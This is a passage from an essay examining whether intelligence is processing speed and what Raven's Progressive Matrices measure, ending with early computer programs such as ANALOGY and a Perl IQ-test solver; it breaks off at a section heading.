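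In *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities*, Nettelbeck (2001) still considers the inspection time task a measure of low-level processes that contribute to intelligence, but no longer thinks it measures the speed of a single mechanism. Perhaps intelligent people simply understand the task sooner and pay closer attention. Inspection time would then be "just another task that clever people perform well", in the words of two researchers whom Eisma and de Winter quote.

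### The diffusion model

Anderson recounts an early objection to using reaction times to measure processing speed. People who try to respond quickly must also avoid making too many errors, so their times partly reflect how they balance speed against accuracy. The diffusion model, a mathematical description of quick decisions between two answers, separates a person's caution from the quality of their processing.

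Suppose that someone has to decide whether a grid contains more black dots or more white ones. According to the model, the person gathers evidence moment by moment and keeps a running total. The evidence is noisy, so some of it favours white even when most of the dots are black. When the total reaches an upper boundary, the person answers "black", and when it reaches a lower boundary, "white". Four quantities determine how this goes:

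- The drift rate, v, is the average rate at which the total moves towards the correct boundary.
- The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two boundaries. Cautious people set them further apart.
- The starting point, z, is midway between the boundaries unless the person leans towards one answer from the outset.
- The non-decision time, t₀, is the time spent on everything else, such as seeing the grid and pressing the button.

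Researchers can estimate these quantities separately because each affects speed and accuracy differently. A higher drift rate makes answers faster and more accurate, a wider separation makes them slower and more accurate, and a longer non-decision time makes them slower without affecting accuracy. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce a person's right and wrong answers and the spread of their response times.

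If the total starts midway and the noise has a standard size, the model gives two formulas:

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−va))

average response time = t₀ + (a ÷ 2v) × (1 − e^(−va)) ÷ (1 + e^(−va))

Here are three invented people, each with a non-decision time of 0.3 seconds:

| | Drift rate | Boundary separation | Accuracy | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.49 s |
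| Ben | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.78 s |
| Cara | 3 | 2 | 99.8% | 0.63 s |

Ann and Ben have the same drift rate, but Ben is slower because he is more cautious. Someone who looked only at response times would rank Ann first, even though Cara has the highest drift rate.

This may be what happened in *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* (Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave 916 people a dot task like this one and a set of working-memory tests, which correlate 0.67 with Raven's. To avoid steering the result, they registered their analysis in advance, and the analyst prepared it on data with the memory scores shuffled. People with better working memory had higher drift rates, with correlations of 0.24 on easy grids and 0.28 on hard ones, but they did not respond faster. Differences in caution are the obvious explanation, but the researchers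 could not confirm it, because comparing people of similar caution did not consistently produce the pattern they expected.

*Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2019) reports a somewhat larger correlation of 0.39 between drift rate and fluid intelligence. The 223 adults in the study decided whether a digit had appeared in a list they had just seen, and whether two letters matched. More intelligent participants also had shorter non-decision times and set their boundaries closer together, so the correlation of −0.54 between fluid intelligence and raw reaction time reflects all three differences. Processing speed was one of the four components of the intelligence test, which probably strengthened all of these correlations.

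### Speed or efficiency

Psychologists often call drift rate "processing speed", and if they are right, its correlation with intelligence supports premise 1. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) dispute the label in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*. Drift rate measures progress towards the *correct* answer, so someone who quickly takes in a lot of irrelevant detail will have a low drift rate.

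A second model separates speed from efficiency. In it, evidence for each answer accumulates separately, and the person gives the answer whose evidence reaches a threshold first. Here, speed means the average of the two rates at which evidence accumulates, and efficiency means the difference between them. Suppose one person gathers 4 units of evidence per second for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, while another gathers 3 and 1. The first person is faster, with an average of 3.5 against 2, but the second is more efficient, with a difference of 2 against 1.

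Weigard and colleagues fitted both models to data from about 1,070 young adults, more than 9,000 children aged 9 and 10, and 226 people recruited online. Drift rate correlated with efficiency at 0.59 to 0.89, but with speed at only 0.14 to 0.35. Participants in the two large samples had also taken a broad set of cognitive tests, and the table shows how much of the variation in their overall scores each quantity explained. In the easier task, participants judged whether a picture matched a target. In the harder one, they judged whether it matched the picture shown two places earlier.

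| | Efficiency | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, easier task | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Adults, harder task | 20.5% | 0.2% |
| Children, easier task | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| Children, harder task | 20.2% | 0.6% |

The harder task is also a test of working memory, so the 5% and 15% from the easier one are better evidence about basic processing. The near-zero figures for speed are striking in samples this large. They depend on the second model describing fairly how people decide, although it fitted the data very well. Defenders of speed could also object that the model's "speed" is not the speed of a mental processor, since some researchers interpret it as urgency or arousal. But the processor theory would then still lose its best evidence, drift rate, which mostly measures something other than speed.

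Higher test scores go with the ability to pick out the evidence that matters for the task. This counts against the version of premise 1 in which intelligence is a rate, but it does not refute every version, because this kind of efficiency is still a way of processing information.

### Working memory and attention

Weigard and colleagues suggest that efficiency may reflect selective attention and cognitive control. Many psychologists think these abilities, together with working memory, explain general intelligence better than speed does. Working memory holds and updates information while a person uses it. The operation span test measures this by having people remember a list of letters while checking sums. Attention control keeps a person on task despite distractions and habits. In the antisaccade test, a signal flashes on one side of the screen, and the person must look to the opposite side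 to see a letter that appears for a tenth of a second. Both abilities would help with a matrix problem that has more than one rule. Process overlap theory likewise attributes the general factor to control processes that many tests share.

Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026) compared the candidates directly in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*. They gave 255 students 24 tasks and repeated the whole set two weeks later. Three tasks measured fluid intelligence, including Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Three others measured speed. One was a four-choice reaction task, and in the other two students judged as quickly as possible whether two strings of digits or letters were the same. The researchers then estimated the ability shared by the tasks in each group and correlated these abilities. This removes much of the measurement error, so the correlations are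 stronger than those between single tasks, such as the −0.40 between Raven's scores and choice reaction times on the first attempt.

| Correlation with fluid intelligence | First attempt | Second attempt | Stable part, both attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Working memory | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Attention control | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Speed predicted fluid intelligence as well as the other measures did on the first attempt, but less well on the second. The gap was larger still in the last column, where Robison and colleagues separated stable abilities from the effects of particular tasks and days. The comparison somewhat understates the role of speed, because two of the three speed tasks were unreliable. Scores on the letter-comparison task correlated only 0.34 with scores two weeks later. However, the fluid intelligence tests had time limits, including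 ten minutes for 18 matrix problems, which gives fast workers an advantage whatever the source of their reasoning ability.

Supporters of the speed explanation can reasonably reply that tests of attention control may really measure speed. Robison and colleagues also used three newer attention tasks, in which students had 90 seconds to answer as many questions with conflicting cues as they could. Performance on these tasks correlated 0.90 with processing speed on the first attempt and 0.82 on the second. On the first attempt, a single ability was enough to explain performance on both sets of tasks. Löffler and colleagues, whose work Robison's group discusses, scored control tasks by drift rate, a measure of how fast people take in information, and concluded that this speed is all the tasks have in common. When Robison and colleagues scored five of their own tasks this way, drift rate correlated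 0.77 with fluid intelligence on the first attempt and 0.82 on the second.

Speed could also improve working memory. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* (Schmitz, Rotter and Wilhelm, 2018) describes the argument that processing new information and rehearsing old information compete for the same limited time, so a faster person has more time left for rehearsal. There is also biological evidence linking speed and intelligence. Luciano (2001) cites studies that found a genetic contribution to the link. Schubert and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 122 of their participants and found that certain responses came earlier in more intelligent people, with a correlation of −0.85 between the timing of the responses and fluid intelligence.

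This evidence makes it hard to maintain that attention control is unrelated to speed. But much of it relies on drift rate, which Weigard and colleagues have shown to be mainly a measure of efficiency. The brain responses in Schubert's study accompany attention and memory updating, so early responses could equally indicate good control. A shared genetic influence also doesn't show which ability comes first. Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) argue that attention control is fundamental to linking basic sensory processing with fluid intelligence, and they apply this view to inspection time. The two sides disagree more about what to call the ability these tasks share than about the data. Lehrl and Fischer's formula for short-term memory capacity combines both candidates, speed and memory.

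### Childhood and old age

Anderson argues that processing speed explains differences in intelligence between people, but that children's intelligence develops through control processes such as working memory and inhibition (holding back an unwanted response). Reaction times shorten during childhood, but in one of his experiments, 11-year-olds were faster than 7-year-olds only when the task made heavy demands on choosing a response. In another study of children, inspection time was more closely related to IQ, and reaction time to mental age. He concludes that the underlying speed of processing doesn't change as children grow up, and that IQ and mental age measure different things.

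Anderson admits that his view is far from accepted, partly because no task measures only speed or only control. The results of Weigard and colleagues also fit poorly with it. The children they studied were all 9 or 10 years old, so their scores differed mostly because of differences between individuals rather than stages of development. Yet efficiency, which may well depend on control, predicted those scores, and speed did not.

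Data on ageing support his more general point that different causes can lie behind the same kind of score. Older adults in Schubert's study had slower reactions and lower fluid intelligence, and differences in reaction time accounted for about 72% of the link between age and intelligence. But their drift rates, which best distinguish more intelligent people from less intelligent ones, were not lower. They were slower because they were more cautious and had longer non-decision times. The oldest participant was 61, and the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, so drift rate may still decline later in life.

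### From differences between people to what intelligence is

None of these correlations is high enough to establish that general intelligence is processing speed. Even the corrected figure of −0.51 for inspection time leaves about three quarters of the variation in IQ unexplained. The correlation of 0.75 between speed and fluid intelligence in Robison's study leaves 44% of the variation in fluid intelligence unexplained. The causal direction is also uncertain. Intelligent people may be faster on simple tasks partly because they understand the instructions better and concentrate more.

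Even a perfect correlation between processing speed and test scores would not show that intelligence consists of fast processing. If a hundred cars were identical except for the wear on their tyres, the tyres might explain all the differences in their lap times. That would not make good tyres the only thing a fast car needs, and tyres alone cannot go anywhere. The engine matters far more, but it explains none of the differences because every car has the same one.

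Nearly everyone can recognise objects, form concepts, understand instructions and notice that two things are alike in some respect. An ability that people share equally cannot explain why their scores differ, even if it is essential to intelligence. Even if speed explained every difference in human scores, a router's speed would not make it more intelligent, because it has none of these abilities.

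The same people do well at pressing a button when a light comes on and at completing verbal analogies, though the two tasks have almost nothing in common. This is a reasonable argument for looking for a shared basic process. Defenders of speed could argue that faster processing is a natural explanation, but efficient selection of relevant evidence would explain the pattern too, and it fits the results of Weigard and colleagues better.

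## What Raven's Progressive Matrices measure in people

Researchers on both sides of the dispute about speed and attention use Raven's Progressive Matrices as a test of reasoning. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that the test measures general intelligence itself. That idea goes back to the test's origins. John Raven, who devised it, was a student of Spearman. Spearman thought the general factor involved "the eduction of relations", or working out how things are related, which is mostly what a matrix problem requires.

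The Standard version has 60 problems in five sets of twelve, and each set starts easy and gets harder. In the earliest problems, the test taker fills a gap in a pattern, and later ones use the three-by-three grid. The Advanced version, for adults of higher ability, has 12 practice problems and a main set of 36, with a time limit of 40 minutes. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) cites results on the main set from 2,256 British adults, including air force recruits and applicants for jobs as telephone engineers. Hardly anyone missed the first problems, and the great majority missed the last few, partly because they ran out of time.

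Raven used intuition and clinical experience to rank his types of problem. Later developers used the British results to decide which problems to keep and how to order them, without any theory of how people solve them. So the test combines Raven's ideas about reasoning with statistics on what people find hard.

Raven's test owes its reputation largely to how its scores correlate with scores on other tests. In one study, 241 high-school students took a wide range of tests, and the researchers drew a map on which tests with highly correlated scores lay close together. Raven's test was near the centre, along with other complex reasoning tests. Simpler tests lay towards the edge, in separate groups for words, numbers and shapes. Carpenter and colleagues took this as a sign that the test is a good measure of intelligence, and that an account of how people solve it would explain much of their reasoning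 on other tests.

### Five rules

Carpenter and her colleagues found that five types of rule were enough to describe nearly all the problems they examined.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature stays the same within the row but differs between rows | All lines are vertical in the top row and horizontal in the next |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | A feature increases or decreases from cell to cell | One square, two squares, three squares |
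| Figure addition or subtraction | Combining the first two cells, or taking one from the other, gives the third | A circle, a cross, a circle with a cross in it |
| Distribution of three | Three different values each appear once | A diamond, a triangle, a square |
| Distribution of two | A feature appears in two cells and is missing from the third | A vertical line, a vertical line, no line |

Test takers also have to work out which marks belong together. One difficult problem contains rectangles, curves and straight lines, which have to be grouped by direction. The horizontal marks follow two distribution-of-three rules, one for their number and one for their shape, and the vertical marks follow the same two rules separately. Most people would start by looking for a rule for each shape, but no such rules exist. Someone who starts this way has to notice that the grouping doesn't work and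 try another.

### Eye movements and thinking aloud

Carpenter and colleagues gave 34 problems from the Advanced version to 12 students at Carnegie Mellon University. The students talked aloud as they worked, while a device tracked where they looked. Each student made between 2 and 20 errors, with an average of 10.5. Another 22 students solved similar problems in silence and then described the rules they had used.

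The number of rules in a problem, not counting constant rules, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between problems. Students in the first group got 6% of the problems wrong when the only rule was a progression, 29% when it was a distribution of three, and 66% when there were three distribution-of-three rules.

Students found the rules one at a time. In problems with two distribution-of-three rules, they stated the first after about 10 seconds and the second about 10 seconds later. With three rules, each rule took about 24 seconds. Their eye movements fit this description. As the number of rules rose from one to three, the average number of times a student looked along a whole row or column rose from 7 to 25. Students also looked back and forth between pairs of cells more often, but each comparison was no longer than before. A hard problem seems to require more comparisons of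 the same simple kind. The evidence for the hardest problems is limited, because the eye-movement figures come from six of the better students and include only five correct solutions to problems with three rules.

High and low scorers both worked in small steps, so Carpenter and her colleagues suspected that they differed in how well they kept track of the steps. They tested this with a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest disc, the player must first move the pile above it, which means first moving the pile above the second-largest disc, and so on. The researchers first taught this strategy to 45 students, so the students had little left to discover but still had to remember many unfinished goals.

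Errors on the puzzle correlated 0.77 with errors on Raven's test, which is about as high as the correlation between people's scores when they take Raven's test twice. The correlation fell to 0.57 without the nine lowest scorers. This is still high for two tasks that look so different, especially since the puzzle has no hidden rules to find.

### FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN

To check their account, Carpenter and her colleagues wrote two programs, FAIRAVEN, which imitates the median student, and BETTERAVEN, which imitates the best. Neither program can process images, so people typed in descriptions of the figures, such as a diamond and a dark vertical line.

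FAIRAVEN consists of 121 if–then instructions. It compares neighbouring cells in the top row, records what is the same and what differs, and checks whether the pattern fits one of its rules. It does the same for the second row and puts the rules in a general form. Then it applies them to the bottom row, constructs the missing figure and searches for it among the eight options. It solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student.

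Its failures had three causes. It lacked the distribution-of-two rule. It matched marks that had the same name and could not undo a match that was wrong. It also tested several rules at once and lost track of them.

BETTERAVEN includes the missing rule and an extra component that sets goals, records which ones it has reached and backtracks when an approach fails. It also searches for only one rule at a time. It solved 32 problems and failed only the two that fit none of the five types of rule.

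The researchers then damaged BETTERAVEN in different ways. In some versions, rules and goals competed for limited memory, so the program began to lose its goals once it held more than a certain number of rules.

| Program | Problems solved out of 34 |
|---|---|
| BETTERAVEN | 32 |
| Memory for five rules | 28 |
| Memory for four rules | 24 |
| Memory for three rules | 21 |
| No distribution-of-two rule | 23 |
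| FAIRAVEN | 23 |

Carpenter and her colleagues concluded that everyone who takes the test breaks problems into manageable parts and works through them. People differ in how well they form abstract relations, such as one involving a missing figure, and manage a large set of goals in working memory. This agrees with the high correlations that later studies found between working memory and fluid intelligence.

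The programs do not match the students exactly. FAIRAVEN solved all the easier problems and failed 90% of the harder ones, whereas students near the median failed 17% of the easier problems and 70% of the harder ones. The researchers also gave both programs their rules in advance. They argue that this matters little for most of the rules, because every student described the common ones on at least one problem. The exception is the distribution of two rule, and knowing it does seem to be part of what distinguishes better students.

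A more serious limit is that all the students were at university. People with low scores often work differently, such as by looking at the options early and ruling some out. In a study of 425 US Navy recruits, the Raven's scores of the lower-scoring half were almost useless as a measure of anything general when taken without training, correlating only 0.08 with a broad set of aptitude tests. The correlation was 0.43 when the recruits took the test as part of training that discouraged such shortcuts. The training made no difference for the upper half.

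Equal scores can also reflect different thinking in different generations. Fox (2013) compared people born around 1940 with people born around 1990 and found that, at the same raw score, the older group had worked out more rules. The test therefore lacked measurement invariance, meaning that scores did not relate to ability in the same way in both groups.

### How pure a measure it is

Psychologists have often called Raven's test a pure measure of the general factor. Gilles Gignac disputes this in *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015), which sets out three conditions that a pure measure would have to meet:

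- It correlates extremely highly with the general factor.
- It shares nothing further with a narrower group of tests, such as other tests of fluid reasoning.
- It requires almost no skill that is specific to the test itself.

The first condition is very demanding. If people's scores correlate about 0.8 when they take the test twice, about 80% of the variation is consistent and the rest is chance. In a pure measure, the general factor would account for all of that 80%, which requires a loading of about 0.9. The matrix test in the UK Biobank sample had a loading of 0.55. The comparison is a little unfair because that test was not Raven's and the general factor came from only four tests, but the gap is large. Gignac describes earlier findings on Raven's own loading as very mixed.

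Carpenter's study gives a reason to doubt the third condition. Knowing to look for a feature that appears in two cells and is missing from the third helps with matrix problems, but it is hard to see how it would help define a word. She and her colleagues also cite an experiment in which sixth-graders improved their scores on the practice set after being taught a general strategy for solving the problems.

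The Flynn effect is further evidence that Raven's test does not measure general intelligence alone. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) reports gains on Raven's of up to 15 IQ points per generation, compared with 2 or 3 points in half a century on tests of vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Such different gains would be difficult to explain if all these tests mainly measured one general ability and Raven's measured nothing else.

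Defenders have a good reply to part of this. In studies that Kovacs and Conway cite, where people took many kinds of test, the factor that fluid reasoning tests share correlates between 0.93 and 1 with the general factor, g. So whatever matrix problems have in common with other reasoning tests is very close to g. But this result comes from combining several tests, which removes much of the chance and test-specific skill that affect any single one. A score from Raven's test alone still includes both. Raven's is probably one of the best single tests of g, but psychologists who want a good estimate should give people several different tests.

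### A factor and a capacity

Even a pure measure of the general factor would measure a single capacity only if such a capacity causes the factor. Kovacs and Conway give the example of John, who does well on tests of vocabulary and mental rotation (imagining how an object looks when turned). From the positive manifold, we can predict that someone who does well on one of these tests will probably do well on the other, but we can't conclude that John used the same ability for both. Even Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, wrote that g is not a mental process.

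Kovacs and Conway also point out that brain damage can impair spatial abilities while leaving verbal ones intact, and vice versa. If a person used only one ability for both spatial and verbal tests, damage could not impair performance on just one of them. Supporters of g can answer that each test also requires narrower abilities, and that the damage affects those. This answer is reasonable, but it means that the general ability explains less of people's performance.

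For comparison, doctors could combine blood pressure, lung function and muscle strength into a general health score. The score might predict a great deal, but it wouldn't cause anyone's lungs to work well. Psychologists call such a variable formative because its components produce it. A reflective variable causes its indicators, as a fever causes high readings on several thermometers. Premise 1 requires g to be reflective, but three theories explain the positive manifold without that assumption.

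### Sampling theory

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a general factor can appear without a general ability. In his theory, the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose that everyone has 100 bonds. People differ in the strength of each bond, and a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. A person's score on a test is the total strength of the bonds it uses. Matrix problems use 90 of the bonds, vocabulary questions 40 and a musical pitch test 10, all selected at random. Then about 90% of the 40 vocabulary bonds, or 36, will also be among the matrix bonds. The expected correlation is

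shared bonds ÷ √(bonds in one test × bonds in the other) = 36 ÷ √(90 × 40) = 0.6.

| Pair of tests | Shared bonds | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices and vocabulary | 36 | 0.6 |
| Matrices and pitch | 9 | 0.3 |
| Vocabulary and pitch | 4 | 0.2 |

All the correlations are positive, and a single general factor reproduces them exactly. The loadings are 0.95 for matrices, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.32 for pitch, each the square root of the share of bonds that the test uses. The matrix test has the highest loading because it uses the most bonds, but a psychologist who saw only the scores would conclude that it was an almost pure measure of general intelligence.

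Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). *Measuring mental capacity*, a later paper on the same model, notes that test scores cannot statistically distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's. Critics have therefore looked for other evidence, and observe that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few bonds. They also note that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to use much the same bonds, yet the two correlate only modestly. Finally, brain damage can impair very specific abilities, whereas sampling theory predicts that it will impair many at once.

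Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman on other grounds. He argues that if any bond can contribute to any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. Tredoux also objects that Thomson's theory doesn't explain how the mind would divide a problem among its bonds and combine the partial answers. That is a fair objection to a theory of thinking, and Carpenter's results suggest that such coordination matters a great deal. But Thomson mainly needed to show that positive correlations can arise without a single cause, and his example does show that.

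### Mutualism

Abilities could also be independent at first and become correlated because they help one another develop. A child with a good memory learns words more easily, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) compares the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water may also have more fish and more varied plants because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another, so biologists would not have to assume a general lake factor to explain the correlation.

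The researchers adapted an equation that biologists use for populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all other abilities j

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The growth rate is aᵢ, and Kᵢ is the limit that the ability would reach on its own, set for example by the size of a brain system. Mᵢⱼ is the help that it gets from ability j. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which simplifies to

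xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Each ability therefore ends up at its own limit plus what the others contribute. Suppose the only abilities are memory and vocabulary, and M is 0.5 in both directions. Dana has a limit of 5 for memory and 2 for vocabulary, and Eli has a limit of 2 for both. Eli reaches 4 in both abilities. Dana reaches 8 in memory and 6 in vocabulary, because 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 and 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. She ends up with the better vocabulary even though she and Eli have the same limit for it.

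van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits were independent of one another, and every M was 0.05. The final abilities had correlations close to 0.5, and a single general factor described them well. Without the mutual help, the correlations were close to zero. The researchers also simulated a population in which the abilities did not help one another but had correlated limits, as they would if one resource lay behind them all. The results looked almost the same, so correlations in adults are poor evidence for deciding between the two explanations.

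Evidence from children should be more useful, because if abilities become correlated when each helps the others develop, the general factor should grow stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested for this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor became slightly stronger up to about age 10, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. The study did not confirm mutualism, though it reported important limitations. Mutualism shows how the positive manifold could arise, but there is still little direct evidence that it does arise this way.

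### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea of overlap but add that the processes tests share most are executive ones, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distracting responses. Nearly every test requires some of them, whereas a process for imagining rotated shapes helps only on certain tests.

In one number series problem, the series is 2, 4, 8 and the options for the next number are 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people immediately think of 16, which is not an option. They have to suppress that answer and look for another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. A matrix problem has different content, but someone whose first idea about it fails must also abandon an attractive idea and look for another.

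Weaknesses in executive processes are particularly costly in this theory, because strength elsewhere cannot make up for them. For an item that requires attention control and spatial skill, a simplified version of the formula is

chance of a correct answer = chance of coping with the attention demands × chance of coping with the spatial demands.

The following numbers are invented:

| | Weak spatial skill (0.5) | Strong spatial skill (0.9) |
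|---|---|---|
| Weak attention control (0.3) | 15% | 27% |
| Strong attention control (0.9) | 45% | 81% |

Better spatial skill adds 36 percentage points for people with strong attention control but only 12 for those with weak control, who often fail before their spatial skill can help. Among people with weak control, scores on very different tests will therefore depend mainly on the same executive processes and correlate more highly. This fits Spearman's old finding that the general factor accounts for more of the variation in groups with lower ability. The theory also explains why matrix tests have high loadings on the general factor. They require little verbal or numerical knowledge, so differences in executive processes account for more of the variation in scores.

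This theory fits Carpenter's results best, since holding on to one rule while looking for another is an executive task. But it is the closest of the three to the view it opposes. One reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016), makes that point in its title. If the same processes affect nearly every test, a defender of g could call them general intelligence. Kovacs and Conway would answer that they are several processes, because people who do well on one test of executive control often do not do especially well on another. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index of specific abilities, much as a cost-of-living index usefully summarises many prices without causing any of them.

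### Matrix scores and processing capacity

Under all three theories, someone with a high matrix score will probably do well on other mental tests, so psychologists can still use the test for prediction. The claim that the test measures an information-processing capacity is much harder to defend. If mutualism is right, two people may reach the same score because one has an exceptional memory and the other an exceptional command of language. If process overlap theory is right, a low score may come from failing to suppress a wrong idea or from forgetting the goal, and psychologists cannot tell which from the score alone.

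Sampling theory supports premise 1 the most. A person's capacity could be the total strength of their bonds, and *Measuring mental capacity* proposes a way to estimate it from test scores. However, Thomson's bonds could be almost anything that affects performance, including pieces of information and practised skills. People could therefore increase this capacity by learning facts, without processing information any faster or holding more of it in mind.

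Two limited versions of BETTERAVEN show how little a matrix score can reveal about capacity. One lacked a piece of knowledge, the distribution-of-two rule, and solved 23 problems. The other had every rule but less working memory, with room for only four rules at a time, and solved 24. Working memory is much closer than knowledge of a rule to what premise 1 means by capacity, but anyone who saw only the scores would think the two programs were almost equally able and couldn't tell which had the smaller memory.

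## Programs written to solve intelligence tests

Programmers can study a test before they write a program to take it. Carpenter and her colleagues did this when they wrote BETTERAVEN, and other researchers had been writing programs for intelligence tests since the early 1960s. These programs' scores are the oldest evidence for premise 3, that some computer systems outscore people on such tests.

### ANALOGY

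*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) described ANALOGY, a program that answered questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?", which were common in American college admission tests. ANALOGY was apparently the largest program anyone had written in LISP, a programming language that early AI researchers favoured. Its two halves did not fit into the computer's memory together, so the first half described the figures on punched cards, and the second half read the cards and looked for the answer.

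In one problem, figure A is a dot above a triangle with a small rectangle inside it. Figure B has no dot, and the rectangle stands to the left of the triangle. Figure C is a dot above another closed shape with a Z inside it. ANALOGY worked through the problem as follows:

1. It split each figure into separate objects.
2. It calculated how the objects were related, for example that the rectangle was inside the triangle. To check this, it drew a line from the rectangle to the edge of the picture and counted how often the line crossed the triangle. An odd number meant "inside".
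3. It looked for objects that matched from one figure to another, allowing for rotation, reflection and changes of size.
4. It wrote a rule that turned A into B: remove the dot, and move the inner object to the left of the outer one.
5. For each possible answer, it removed just enough detail from the rule for the same rule to turn C into that answer.
6. It chose the answer whose rule kept the most detail.

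| Answer | What it shows | How well the rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Z inside the shape, with the dot above | Rejected, because nothing has gone |
| 2 | The Z to the left of the shape | Fits best |
| 3 | The Z inside the shape | Fits less well, because the Z has not moved |
| 4 | The dot above the shape | Fits less well, because the Z has gone instead of the dot |
| 5 | The Z alone | Rejected, because two objects have gone |

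ANALOGY chose answer 2, the same answer as everyone Evans had asked. The method was also fairly flexible. When Evans changed the correct answer to another problem so that the original rule no longer fitted, the program found a different rule that led to the changed figure.

Evans entered the coordinates and curvature of every line by hand. He thought a fairly simple program could produce these descriptions from a scanned picture. He also chose which relations the program could detect and how it measured the strength of a rule.

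ANALOGY never took a complete test, but Evans estimated that it could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 problems on a typical one. The median among college-preparatory students was 17 in ninth grade and 20 in twelfth grade. Evans expected improvements to raise the program's score to perhaps 25, which would have put it above the typical student on this one kind of question. Although people find geometric analogy problems hard enough to be useful in a test, *Machine generation of geometric analogy problems* (1978) later concluded that most are rather simple for a computer, because a small set of building blocks can represent many of them.

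### A Perl program that takes IQ tests

AI researchers then largely ignored intelligence tests for about twenty years, according to *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a history by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. Researchers who returned to the tests in the 1980s and 1990s mostly wanted to understand human thinking. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003), Sanghi and Dowe instead set out to show how easily an unintelligent program could pass. Their program was about 960 lines of Perl.

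The program first looked for keywords to identify the type of question. If a question contained "insert", "what" or "which" together with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series", the program treated it as a series to continue. It then checked whether the series consisted of digits or letters and compared it with the types most common in IQ tests. These include arithmetic progressions (add the same number each time), geometric progressions (multiply by the same number), Fibonacci series (add the two previous numbers) and series of powers.

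An invented example is the question "What is the next number in the series 3, 6, 12, 24?" The words "what" and "number" mark it as a series question, and the terms contain only digits. If the program tries the types in the order above, it first calculates the differences between neighbouring terms. These are 3, 6 and 12, so the series is not arithmetic. The ratios are all 2, so the series is geometric and the answer is 24 × 2 = 48.

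A program can find a rule that fits a number series and still be marked wrong, because more than one rule can fit. In the series 2, 3, 5, 8, each term from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it, which makes the next term 13. But the differences between the terms are 1, 2 and 3, so a test designer might expect the next difference to be 4 and the answer to be 12.

The program also solved word-completion questions. In one, the test-taker must find letters that finish a word beginning with "wi" and start a word ending in "nt". The program tried entries from a word list until one fit, such as "se", which makes "wise" and "sent". Someone first had to retype the question as "2-wi-nt". Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions in some way, and a small change in wording could make the program fail.

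The paper listed nine common types of question, but its program handled only three, two of them only in part. It had no method for number matrices, directions, comparisons, pictures, codes or picking the odd one out, and it could not fill a gap in the middle of a series. For each multiple-choice question that could not be put to the program, it received 1/n of a mark, where n is the number of options. This is the average result of blind guessing, so twenty picture questions with five options each would add four marks. The scoring rule is reasonable, since a person who was stuck would guess too.

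| Source of the test | Tests | Program's IQ |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 1 | 108 |
| Eysenck | 8 | 95 to 112.5, average 105.5 |
| Testedich.de | 1 | 84 |
| A Norwegian website | 1 | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 1 | 59 |

The program averaged 96.27 over the twelve tests and scored above 100 on eight of them. Eight of the twelve tests were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and came from a popular paperback. They raise the average, which would be about 83 if each source counted once. Most of the other tests came from websites, and no psychologist gave the program any of the twelve tests under standard conditions.

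The spread of the program's scores is more revealing than the average. The highest and lowest are more than 50 points apart, and Sanghi and Dowe remark that a gap of 70 points between two tests would be rather abnormal. The program did well on tests with many questions about numbers and patterns, and badly on tests that relied more on language and general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe add that the opposite is often true of people.

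### Programs for Raven's matrices

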